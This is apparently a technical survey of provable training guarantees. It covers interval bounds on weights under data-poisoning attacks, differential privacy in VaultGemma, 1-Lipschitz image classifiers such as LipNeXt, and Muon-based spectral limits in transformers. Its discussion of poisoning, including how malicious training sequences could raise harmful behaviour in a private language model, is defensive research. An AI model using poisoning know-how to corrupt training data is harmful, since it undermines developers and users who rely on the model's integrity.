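Researchers can leave training as it is, without confining updates to a safe box, and calculate a box that contains every set of weights training could reach. If every network in that box has the property, so does the network that any run produces.

These runs differ in their training data. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters training examples to make the network misbehave, for instance by giving images the wrong labels. Sosnin and colleagues consider an attacker who can change up to n examples, each by a limited amount, and another who can replace n examples with anything. The starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed, so "every run" means every run from one random seed on a dataset the attacker could produce.

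### Updating the box

The box begins as a single point, the starting weights. Each training step then updates it as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, bound the gradient over all weights in the box. Do this once for the example as it is and once for every version the attacker could make of it.
2. For each weight, add up the upper bounds for the unaltered examples, then add the n largest increases that altering an example could cause. Dividing by the batch size gives an upper bound U on the average gradient. The same calculation with lower bounds gives L.
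3. Move the lower end of the weight's interval by −ηU and the upper end by −ηL.

The proof is by induction on training steps. Every run starts with its weights in the box (initiation). If the weights of every permitted run lie in the box before a step, they lie in the new box after it (consecution), because the new box's bounds combine the most extreme old weights with the most extreme gradients.

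A network with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows how the box grows. It has ten training examples, all with x = 1 and label 1, and the attacker can change one label by up to 1, so the average label lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With squared-error loss ½(w − y)², the average gradient is w minus the average label. Starting from w = 0 with learning rate η = 0.5, the first step on all ten examples puts w in the interval [0.45, 0.55]. Over that interval, the average gradient lies between 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35, so the second step gives the interval [0.625, 0.875].

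The true range after two steps is [0.675, 0.825], because each step moves w halfway towards the average label. A larger w has a larger gradient, so the step subtracts more from it. Interval arithmetic treats w and its gradient as independent, and so pairs the largest w with the smallest gradient. After ten steps the calculated interval is 11.3 wide, while the true one is 0.2 wide. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz showed in *FullCert* (2024) that a box updated in this way can never shrink, because each step adds η times the width of the gradient's interval to the width of the weight's interval.

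The method overestimates the attacker in two other ways. It picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. It also allows n altered examples in every batch, even if the attacker can alter only n in the whole dataset.

An attacker who can insert any example could produce an arbitrarily large gradient. To cover this case, training has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to the range [−κ, κ]. If the attacker inserts n examples into a batch, they can then shift each entry of the batch's summed gradient by at most nκ.

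### Results with interval boxes

In their longest reported run, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units (about 650 weights) to predict household electricity use. One pass through two million examples in batches of 10,000 took about 205 steps. The bound on the test error was still informative when the attacker could make small changes to every example. They calculated this bound throughout training, so it covers the network at intermediate stages as well as at the end. The bound became looser with wider or deeper networks and with higher learning rates. Larger batches made it tighter, because a given number of altered examples then has less influence on the batch average.

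The test on handwritten digits used images reduced to 32 numbers each and only three training steps, each on all 60,000 images. In every test, the guarantee against wrong labels was weaker than that of Deep Partition Aggregation, a method that divides the data among 3,000 networks and lets them vote. Each wrong label can affect only one network, so 100 wrong labels cannot overturn a lead of 201 votes. This method doesn't require bounds on weights, but training the 3,000 networks took about 20 hours, while computing the box took a few seconds.

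Larger networks appear only in fine-tuning experiments that keep the early layers fixed. In one, Sosnin and colleagues taught a classifier of retinal scans to recognise an additional disease, using 3,000 scans of that disease in each batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original classifier's until about 600 of those scans per batch could be mislabelled. Computing the box made each step almost ten times slower in this experiment, but at most about twice as slow in the other three.

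Lorenz and colleagues' FullCert uses the same kind of box but allows small changes to every training example and to the test input. They trained three-layer networks on two tasks: separating the two interlocking half-circles of points in the toy dataset Two-Moons, and telling the digit 1 from 7. When training started from random weights, certified accuracy reached 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on the digits, compared with 50% for guessing. The permitted changes were tiny, at 0.001 per input value for Two-Moons and 0.0001 for the digits. Certified accuracy was higher when training started from a network already trained on 100 trusted examples. This fits the analysis of the box's growth, since such a network has less left to learn from data the attacker can change.

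### Tighter boxes for smaller networks

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes the forced growth by treating each training step as one exact optimisation problem. For every weight, a solver finds the smallest and largest values the step could produce, taking into account that the gradient depends on the weight. In the one-weight example, the interval would never become wider than 0.2.

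MIBP-Cert was tested on Two-Moons with a network of 102 weights, trained for 5 to 10 passes through 100 points. When each input value could change by 0.01, it certified 81.4% of test points, compared with 71.5% for FullCert and 69.0% for the method of Sosnin and colleagues. At changes of 0.001 or less, the three methods performed about equally well. The extra precision requires far more computation. Even at the smallest perturbation, a pass through the data took about 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. Increasing the network from 102 to 152 weights made the first pass take nearly six times as long.

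The solver can also handle uncertain data when there is no attacker. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had left questions unanswered. For 95.8% of the test cases, they proved that the prediction would be the same whatever the missing answers were. However, the predictions were only about 56% accurate.

Even with exact steps, a box loses information between steps because it records the range of each weight but not which combinations of weights can occur together. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a classifier with ten weights, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, one of which could have the wrong label. With interval arithmetic, the widths of the ten final intervals added up to 339.7, and the calculation took about two seconds. Solving each step exactly reduced the total to 198.5 and took about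 five minutes. Solving all 14 steps as a single problem reduced it to 15.3 and took 54 minutes. They also trained the classifier with every possible wrong label and found that each end of these last intervals was a value that at least one run reached.

The final box still contains combinations of weights that training could not produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the data changes, the training run and the final test into one optimisation problem. The solution is either the most damaging attack or a proof that no permitted attack succeeds. The paper does this for small, linear models. The successors to the 2024 methods have made the guarantees much tighter, but they haven't extended them to larger networks.

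### Limiting what each step can learn

Differential privacy has produced guarantees for far larger networks. It limits how much any single training example can change the probability of any result. A training algorithm M that makes random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one lacks a single example. (This ε measures privacy loss and has no connection with the size of a perturbation.) With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose S contains every model that would complete a certain sentence with a particular phone number. If training without the example that contains the number produces such a model with a probability of one in a million, training with it does so with a probability of at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

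The standard method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and co-authors published in 2016. It makes two changes to each update:

θ ← θ − (η/B) (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC z)

Here gᵢ is the gradient from example i, and B is the batch size. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The vector z contains an independent random number for each weight, drawn from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the amount of noise.

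After clipping, removing one example changes the sum by a vector of length at most C. The noise has the same distribution in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinates to align one axis with that vector without changing the noise distribution. Only the coordinate along that axis depends on the example, so the others reveal nothing about it. To tell whether the example was included, an observer would therefore have to detect a shift of at most C in a single number, given noise with standard deviation σC. How hard this is depends only on σ, not on the number of weights or what the network's layers compute.

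The noise also removes the need to track the weights. Two runs that differ in one example soon have different weights, and therefore different gradients on all the other examples. A poisoning bound has to account for this growing difference. The privacy proof instead assumes that an observer sees the weights after every step. Because of the noise, either dataset could have produced those weights, so the proof takes them as given and compares only the possible results of the next step. Clipping without noise would not allow this, since the weights could reveal which dataset had produced them.

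Each step still reveals a little, so the guarantee weakens with every step. If every step uses all the data, k steps reveal as much as one step with the noise divided by √k. For example, 100 steps with σ = 10 reveal as much as one step with σ = 1. Random batches reveal less, because any given example is absent from most of them.

Once training ends, no computation that is independent of the private data can weaken the guarantee (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). A developer could therefore fine-tune the model on unrelated data, changing every weight, without affecting the protection of the original examples.

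### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion weights, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first such model of that size.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training program splits long documents and packs short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to a document, let alone a person. Some documents appear up to seven times in the data, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. For information that appears in seven sequences, the standard bound multiplies ε by seven, to 14, which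 allows the probability of a result to rise by a factor of about 1.2 million. The guarantee is therefore meaningful for text that appears once, but gives almost no formal protection to a fact repeated on many web pages.

Training took 100,000 steps with σ ≈ 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The batch had to be large because the number of weights affects accuracy, even though it plays no part in the privacy proof. Noise in a billion coordinates has a total length about 32,000 times its typical size in one. Dividing that length by VaultGemma's batch size gives about 0.04C, compared with at most C for the average clipped gradient. With a batch a thousand times smaller, the noise would have a length of about 37C, far larger than the gradient. At its actual batch size, the run processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset, on 2,048 of Google's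 TPU chips.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for VaultGemma and two models trained without privacy protection: Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
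| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 partly because of private training and partly because it used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

They also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. They took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the sample. They detected no memorised text, even when they counted near-copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some. The result agrees with the guarantee, although such a test could miss text that a different prompt would extract.

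### Influence and behaviour

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example but doesn't require the model to behave well. A private model can still give dangerous advice if thousands of sequences teach it to. Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning, since one malicious sequence can raise the probability of a harmful behaviour by a factor of at most 7.4, plus δ. But if the attacker controls 100 sequences, the standard bound multiplies ε by 100 and becomes too loose to rule anything out. Poisoning boxes can certify a chosen behaviour directly, such as the correct answer to a particular input, but only where the bounds remain tight enough.

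The two methods can also work together. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) train a network without noise and protect privacy by adding noise to its answers. They use boxes to find the answers that would stay the same if someone replaced several training examples. These answers depend little on any one example, so they need less noise. In three tests, including one that classified film reviews, accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than with the usual amount of noise. This guarantee weakens with each question, because every noisy answer reveals a little more about the training data. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to the weights themselves and holds for any number of questions.

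## Scaling tests on image classifiers with a fixed sensitivity bound

Differential privacy scales to a billion weights because its proof does not depend on what the network computes. A Lipschitz bound does constrain what the network computes, by limiting how sharply the output responds to the input, and researchers have trained image classifiers with up to two billion weights under such a bound. Each layer of these classifiers is 1-Lipschitz (its bound is K = 1), so the whole network is too.

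### From a gap between scores to a certificate

With K = 1, if the top class leads the runner-up by m, no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the network's answer. The worst case is a perturbation that lowers the top score and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. Computing this radius takes one run of the network per image, whereas De Palma's slow verifier needed about 30 hours for 10,000 images.

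The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. IBP experiments usually limit each value separately, so their results are not directly comparable. 1-Lipschitz networks are commonly tested at radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. In a colour image of 224×224 pixels, a perturbation of length 1 could switch one colour of one pixel from fully off to fully on, or change every value equally, by less than one of its 255 steps.

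Orthogonal matrices keep the bound tight because they preserve the length of every vector. Suppose instead that one layer halves the second coordinate of its input and the next layer halves the first. Each layer has K = 1, so the product of the bounds is 1, but together the layers halve every vector. Ten such pairs would shrink the difference between two images about a thousandfold and leave almost no gap between scores. ReLU also shortens vectors because it discards negative values, so many 1-Lipschitz networks use the absolute value or MaxMin, which sorts two numbers into the larger and the smaller.

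The gaps between class scores also have to be wide. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compared two classifiers near one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the correct class led by 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 erased that lead. A 1-Lipschitz network was certified against any perturbation shorter than about 0.24. To widen the gaps, training programs commonly subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score, so that class has to win by more than that amount.

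However, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a wide gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore reduce the loss for images that already have a wide gap, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

### Building the bound into the layers

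Most 1-Lipschitz networks compute their weights from unconstrained parameters. The matrix exponential exp(V − Vᵀ) is one way to do this. The Cayley transform is another. It sets S = V − Vᵀ and computes

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹

which is orthogonal for every V. In the 2×2 case, if S has −a and a off the diagonal, W is a rotation by 2 arctan(a), so a = 1 gives a quarter turn. The exponential requires an infinite series, whereas the Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse.

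Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal. Cayley layers use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into many small matrix multiplications with complex numbers. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series as repeated convolutions and stops after a few terms. Lai and colleagues cite evidence that leaving out the remaining terms can push K above 1. They also found that LOT, which computes a matrix square root by repeated approximation, could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic. The exact formulas behind SOC and LOT guarantee orthogonality for any weights, but the programs only approximate them.

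The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer that Lai and colleagues propose avoids such approximations. It computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses every vector that is a combination of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to them unchanged, so it preserves length.

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduces almost-orthogonal layers (AOL). They divide each column of V by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of VᵀV, which requires neither an inverse nor a series. For example, if V has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then VᵀV has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the first column is divided by √2 and the second by √3. The resulting matrix stretches vectors by factors between 0.41 and 1. K never exceeds 1 whatever V contains, but some vectors may shrink.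 Prach and Lampert report that training makes the matrices nearly orthogonal.

The SLL layer from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) includes the activation function and adds the layer's input back to its output:

x − 2V D⁻¹ ReLU(Vᵀx + b)

In its simplest form, D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums that AOL uses. With a single positive weight and b = 0, the formula reduces to −|x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) bound the whole network at once. Their "sandwich" layers correspond to ordinary networks in which a single weight matrix may have a bound above 1, as long as the neighbouring matrices compensate.

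The choice among these methods affects accuracy less than it affects computation. Lai and colleagues tried seven ways of controlling the bound in one CIFAR-10 classifier, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Memory limits forced them to use fewer layers with some of the methods.

A developer can also leave the network unconstrained and apply randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. Brau and colleagues explain that the exact vote shares, suitably rescaled, have a Lipschitz bound that depends only on the amount of noise. The bound therefore still holds after any weight update. But a program can only estimate the vote shares, which takes thousands of runs per image and leaves a chance, typically below 0.1%, of a false certificate.

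### LipNeXt: updates along the set of orthogonal matrices

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrices themselves and change the optimiser. The update of a matrix X works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G.
2. Remove the part of G that would stretch vectors. The projected gradient is G − X·sym(XᵀG), where sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2. If X = I and G has rows (3, −1) and (2, 5), the result has rows (0, −1.5) and (1.5, 0), which is the direction of a pure rotation.
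3. Convert the result to a skew-symmetric matrix, one that equals minus its own transpose, and apply Adam's averaging and scaling. This gives a small matrix A.
4. Replace X by X·exp(A).

Adam's scaling is harmless here. It divides each entry by a measure of its recent size, and mirrored entries of a skew-symmetric matrix always have equal size, so A remains skew-symmetric and exp(A) is orthogonal. (The published pseudocode omits the conversion in step 3, although the accompanying text requires it.)

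Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but learning rates near 0.001 make A small. If the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, the program uses only I + A + A²/2. For values from 0.05 to 0.25 it adds a third-order term, and for values up to 1 it also adds a fourth-order term. Above 1, it computes the full exponential. The procedure adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

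At regular intervals, the program also returns to the weights from several steps earlier and applies half of the combined update since then, which stabilises training. Averaging the old and new matrices would break orthogonality. For instance, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector by about 29%. Hu and colleagues therefore halve the sum of the matrices A from those steps and apply its exponential to the old weights.

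Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), the program replaces each matrix X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the factors by which X stretches vectors. It then sets every stretch factor to 1, which gives UVᵀ.

The network combines information from neighbouring positions without ordinary convolutions. Each block multiplies its channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of the channels by one position (some in each of the four directions) and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels. Values shifted off one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge, so shifting preserves length. Hu and colleagues proved that, with this wrap-around, a single-channel convolution preserves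 all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### Orthogonality between resets

Brau and colleagues write that optimisers of this type keep a layer exactly 1-Lipschitz at every step. This is true of the full exponential in exact arithmetic, but not of LipNeXt's truncated series. Suppose A is 0.03J, where J is the quarter-turn rotation. LipNeXt would then use I + A + A²/2, and

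(I + A + A²/2)ᵀ(I + A + A²/2) = (1 + 0.03⁴/4) I

Squared lengths therefore grow by a factor of 1.0000002 at each step, so lengths grow by 0.01% over 1,000 steps. A LipNeXt block multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, so if every matrix in a 32-block network drifted this far, K could reach about 1.01.

Orthogonality thus fails consecution, and the reset restores orthogonality once per epoch. The drift is far smaller than with a plain gradient step, but Hu and colleagues give no bound on the drift that would make "K is at most 1.01" an invariant. This matters little for a finished classifier, because a run that ends with a reset has orthogonal matrices up to rounding. Someone who stops training mid-epoch can reset the matrices then.

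Rounding may matter more. Hu and colleagues train in low-precision bfloat16 and don't state which precision they use to compute certificates. Brau and colleagues caution that whether LipNeXt's bound holds depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

Ordinary certifiers have produced false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes such a failure in a certifier that Klas Leino and co-authors released in 2021. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in a digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged. The certifier then calculated a bound that was far too small and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found perturbations within that radius that changed the classifier's answer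 for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

That error came from a bug, but a correct certifier can also fail if the network's own calculations are rounded. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions. For ordinary float32 networks, false certificates appeared only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. This barely changed the outputs in real arithmetic but increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. Of 9,549 images certified at radius 0.3, at least 24 had false certificates.

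Murray also developed a check that accounts for rounding errors. In float32, it lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.3% for a digit classifier and from 36.0% to 27.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In float16, it could not certify anything, and bfloat16 rounds eight times as coarsely as float16. Running LipNeXt in bfloat16 could therefore invalidate certificates computed for exact arithmetic, even if every stored matrix were exactly orthogonal.

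Developers can at least measure the drift of the stored matrices. The common method, power iteration, approaches a matrix's largest stretch factor from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches that factor from above. If the bounds for all the layers multiply to 1.01, the radius must shrink by about 1% to stay valid.

### What larger networks gain

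Before LipNeXt, adding weights had improved accuracy less than hoped. On TinyImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion weights reached 32.1% clean accuracy and 23.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Wang and Manchester's sandwich network reached 33.4% and 24.7% with only 39 million weights. LipNeXt reached 42.5% and 32.0% with 64 million weights, and 45.5% and 35.0% with 256 million.

The next table gives Hu and colleagues' results on the full ImageNet dataset as percentages, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second. LiResNet is an earlier convolutional network that penalises large Lipschitz bounds, and BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. The LipNeXt figures for the two radii come from separately trained networks.

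| Network | Weights | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 | 17.8 |

LipNeXt has a substantial lead at radius 1, but the only network it is compared with there has one fortieth as many weights. At radius 36/255, BRONet, with 86 million weights and two million synthetic training images, had slightly higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt with a billion weights and no synthetic images. More training data can therefore make up for a much smaller network. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised its certified accuracy by only about one percentage point at either radius.

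The clearest evidence of a scaling trend comes from smaller experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. With 32 blocks, widening the network from 1,024 to 2,048 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% to 30.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. Each doubling of width quadrupled the number of weights and added three to four percentage points to certified accuracy. If that trend continued, certifying half the images would take more than a trillion weights.

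Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 64 to 128 blocks lowered it from 26.9% to 26.8%. Among networks with a billion weights, 32 blocks worked best.

On small datasets, larger networks can lose certified accuracy while their clean accuracy rises, which researchers call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding synthetic images raised certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%, and a network with 512 million weights then reached 55.8%. But extra images have diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

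The sensitivity bound no longer makes training slow. On eight H100 GPUs, the billion-weight LipNeXt took less time per epoch than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many weights. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well in bfloat16, while BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at higher precision. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16.

Optimisers can therefore maintain orthogonality in networks with two billion weights, apart from small errors between resets. The resulting sensitivity bound applies to every input, but it doesn't stop an update from changing the network's answer for an image, or from narrowing the gap between the image's top two scores enough to remove its certificate. Even in the final two-billion-weight network, fewer than a quarter of the test images have a correct answer with a certificate at radius 1, and fewer than half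 do at radius 36/255.

LipNeXt, from January 2026, still seems to be the furthest this approach has been scaled. Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial cites no later scaling result. It also reports that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, because ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound.

### Whether the certificates are worth having

Real attackers do not have to limit themselves to tiny changes in pixel values. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this objection in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, along with the opposite one that few attackers can control every pixel. They also concede that practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and rarely use certified defences.

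They answer that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Nobody can specify exactly which images a person would consider similar, but the distance between pixel values is precise enough for a proof. A certificate also ends the cycle of defences that each last only until someone finds a stronger attack. When the check fails, a system can decline to answer.

However, the minimum is very low. Suppose neighbouring values in a 224×224 colour image typically differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting the image by one pixel then produces a change with a length of about 19, which is far beyond the largest radius in the ImageNet tests, although a person would hardly notice it.

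Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory if images of different classes are far enough apart. They do conflict in current networks. Training the two-billion-weight LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. This result is consistent with the theory, which is only that a suitable network exists. Whether training can find one remains open.

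*Position* raises a different objection, that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker can push an image so far into the wrong class that the altered image gets its own certificate. Users who take the certificate as proof that nobody has tampered with the image would then have a false sense of security. Publishing certified radii could even help attackers, who would know which perturbations are too small to be worth trying.

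How much this objection matters depends on how far the attacker can move an image. Suppose a system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.2. If the attacker could have moved it by at most 0.1, the original image lies within the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. If the attacker could have moved it by 0.3, the original may lie outside the region, and the attack may have changed the answer.

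## Scaling tests on language models with constrained weights

LipNeXt constrains weights to obtain certificates, whereas developers of language models do so to keep training stable. During a long training run, the numbers inside a network can grow until the loss jumps (a loss spike) or the run fails. The usual remedy is to add layers that rescale these numbers. Limiting the weights could prevent the growth instead, and strict limits might also bound how sharply the output responds to the input.

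### Muon's bounded updates

The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖ here, is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. To keep it below a limit, a training program has to know how much one update can add. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and co-authors released in 2024, fixes that amount in advance. It averages recent gradients into one matrix, finds its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, sets every stretch factor in Σ to 1, and makes the update

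W ← W − η UVᵀ

The update's spectral norm is therefore η, whatever the gradient's size. An exact decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix multiplications. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2025) derived such iterations and reported that Muon set speed records for training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model.

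AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, typically changes each weight by at most about the learning rate η. It doesn't directly limit the spectral norm of the whole update. If every entry of a 1,000×1,000 update has size η and the same sign, the spectral norm is 1,000η. With random signs, it is only about 63η. A worst-case bound would therefore be far too loose to be useful.

With Muon, weight decay is enough to produce a strict limit. Each step first shrinks W by the fraction ηλ, then adds an update of norm at most η, so

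‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η

Weight decay and the update balance at a norm w where w = (1 − ηλ)w + η, which gives w = 1/λ. If ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ before a step, the norm afterwards is at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ. The bound ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ therefore passes consecution for any data and any loss, provided ηλ ≤ 1. With λ = 0.1, for example, the limit is 10. At η = 0.02, weight decay takes 0.02 off the norm of a matrix at the limit, and the update can add back at most 0.02.

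*Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains the limit geometrically. The new matrix is a weighted average of the old one and −UVᵀ/λ. Both lie in the ball of matrices with norm at most 1/λ, so their average does too. This makes Muon with weight decay a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained optimisation. The same argument applies to several other optimisers, each with its own norm. Signum, for instance, moves every weight by the same amount, so each weight stays between −1/λ and 1/λ.

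The limit holds only if the weights start inside it and UVᵀ is accurate. A Newton–Schulz iteration can overshoot. In the largest experiments described below, it could produce stretch factors of up to 1.145, which raises the guaranteed limit to 1.145/λ.

### Capping the largest stretch factors

Weight decay shrinks all stretch factors in the same proportion, including small ones that are nowhere near the limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, propose a more selective method called spectral soft capping. After each Muon update, it applies two further steps:

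W ← W − α WWᵀW

W ← W + α WWᵀW

Since WWᵀW equals UΣ³Vᵀ, these steps act on each stretch factor s separately. The first replaces s with s − αs³, and the second replaces the result t with t + αt³. Because the change is cubic, it is strong for large factors and negligible for small ones.

Suppose the limit is 1 and an update could raise the largest factor from 1 to 1.1. Setting α to about 0.159 brings a factor of 1.1 back to 1 and changes a factor of 0.2 by less than 0.0001. Spectral normalisation, an older method, would divide the whole matrix by 1.1 and so reduce the factor of 0.2 to about 0.18.

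Newhouse and colleagues proved that for every learning rate there is a smallest α that keeps the norm within the limit after each Muon step. The program finds this α by solving a fourth-degree equation. The proof does not cover AdamW, because the norm of AdamW's updates is not fixed in advance. For AdamW they tried a "spectral hammer", which resets only the largest stretch factor. Several factors can grow in one update, so this method can leave some above the limit.

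They compared the methods in 2,400 small training runs on images and on Shakespeare's text. Muon consistently reached a lower loss with a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers both had about 45% accuracy, but one had a bound of 15 and the other 7,619. The one with the smaller bound withstood stronger attacks. A transformer with two million weights and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in held-out Shakespeare. It had a lower loss than a larger published model, though that model may not have been well tuned.

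### A Lipschitz transformer for internet text

Limiting the weights is not enough to give an ordinary transformer a Lipschitz bound, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. They scaled down the attention scores, removed the layers that rescale activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next), and changed how each block's output is combined with its input. An ordinary transformer computes x + block(x), which can double the bound at every block even if the block's own bound is 1. With 24 blocks, the modified network computes (23x + block(x))/24, which has a bound of 1 if the block's own bound is 1.

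Newhouse and colleagues trained networks of this design with 145 million weights on internet text, and limited every weight matrix after each update. The table gives the share of next tokens that each network predicted correctly on held-out text. The first row is a highly tuned version of NanoGPT with no limits. They use a rescaled spectral norm, in which the length of a list of numbers is their root mean square.

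| Limit on each matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (NanoGPT) | – | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | Hard capping | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8 | Soft capping | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The network in the last row matched NanoGPT's accuracy but needed four times as much training text. When Newhouse and colleagues trained the modified architecture without weight limits, the run diverged. The limits thus kept training stable without the rescaling layers, which is the clearest benefit in these experiments.

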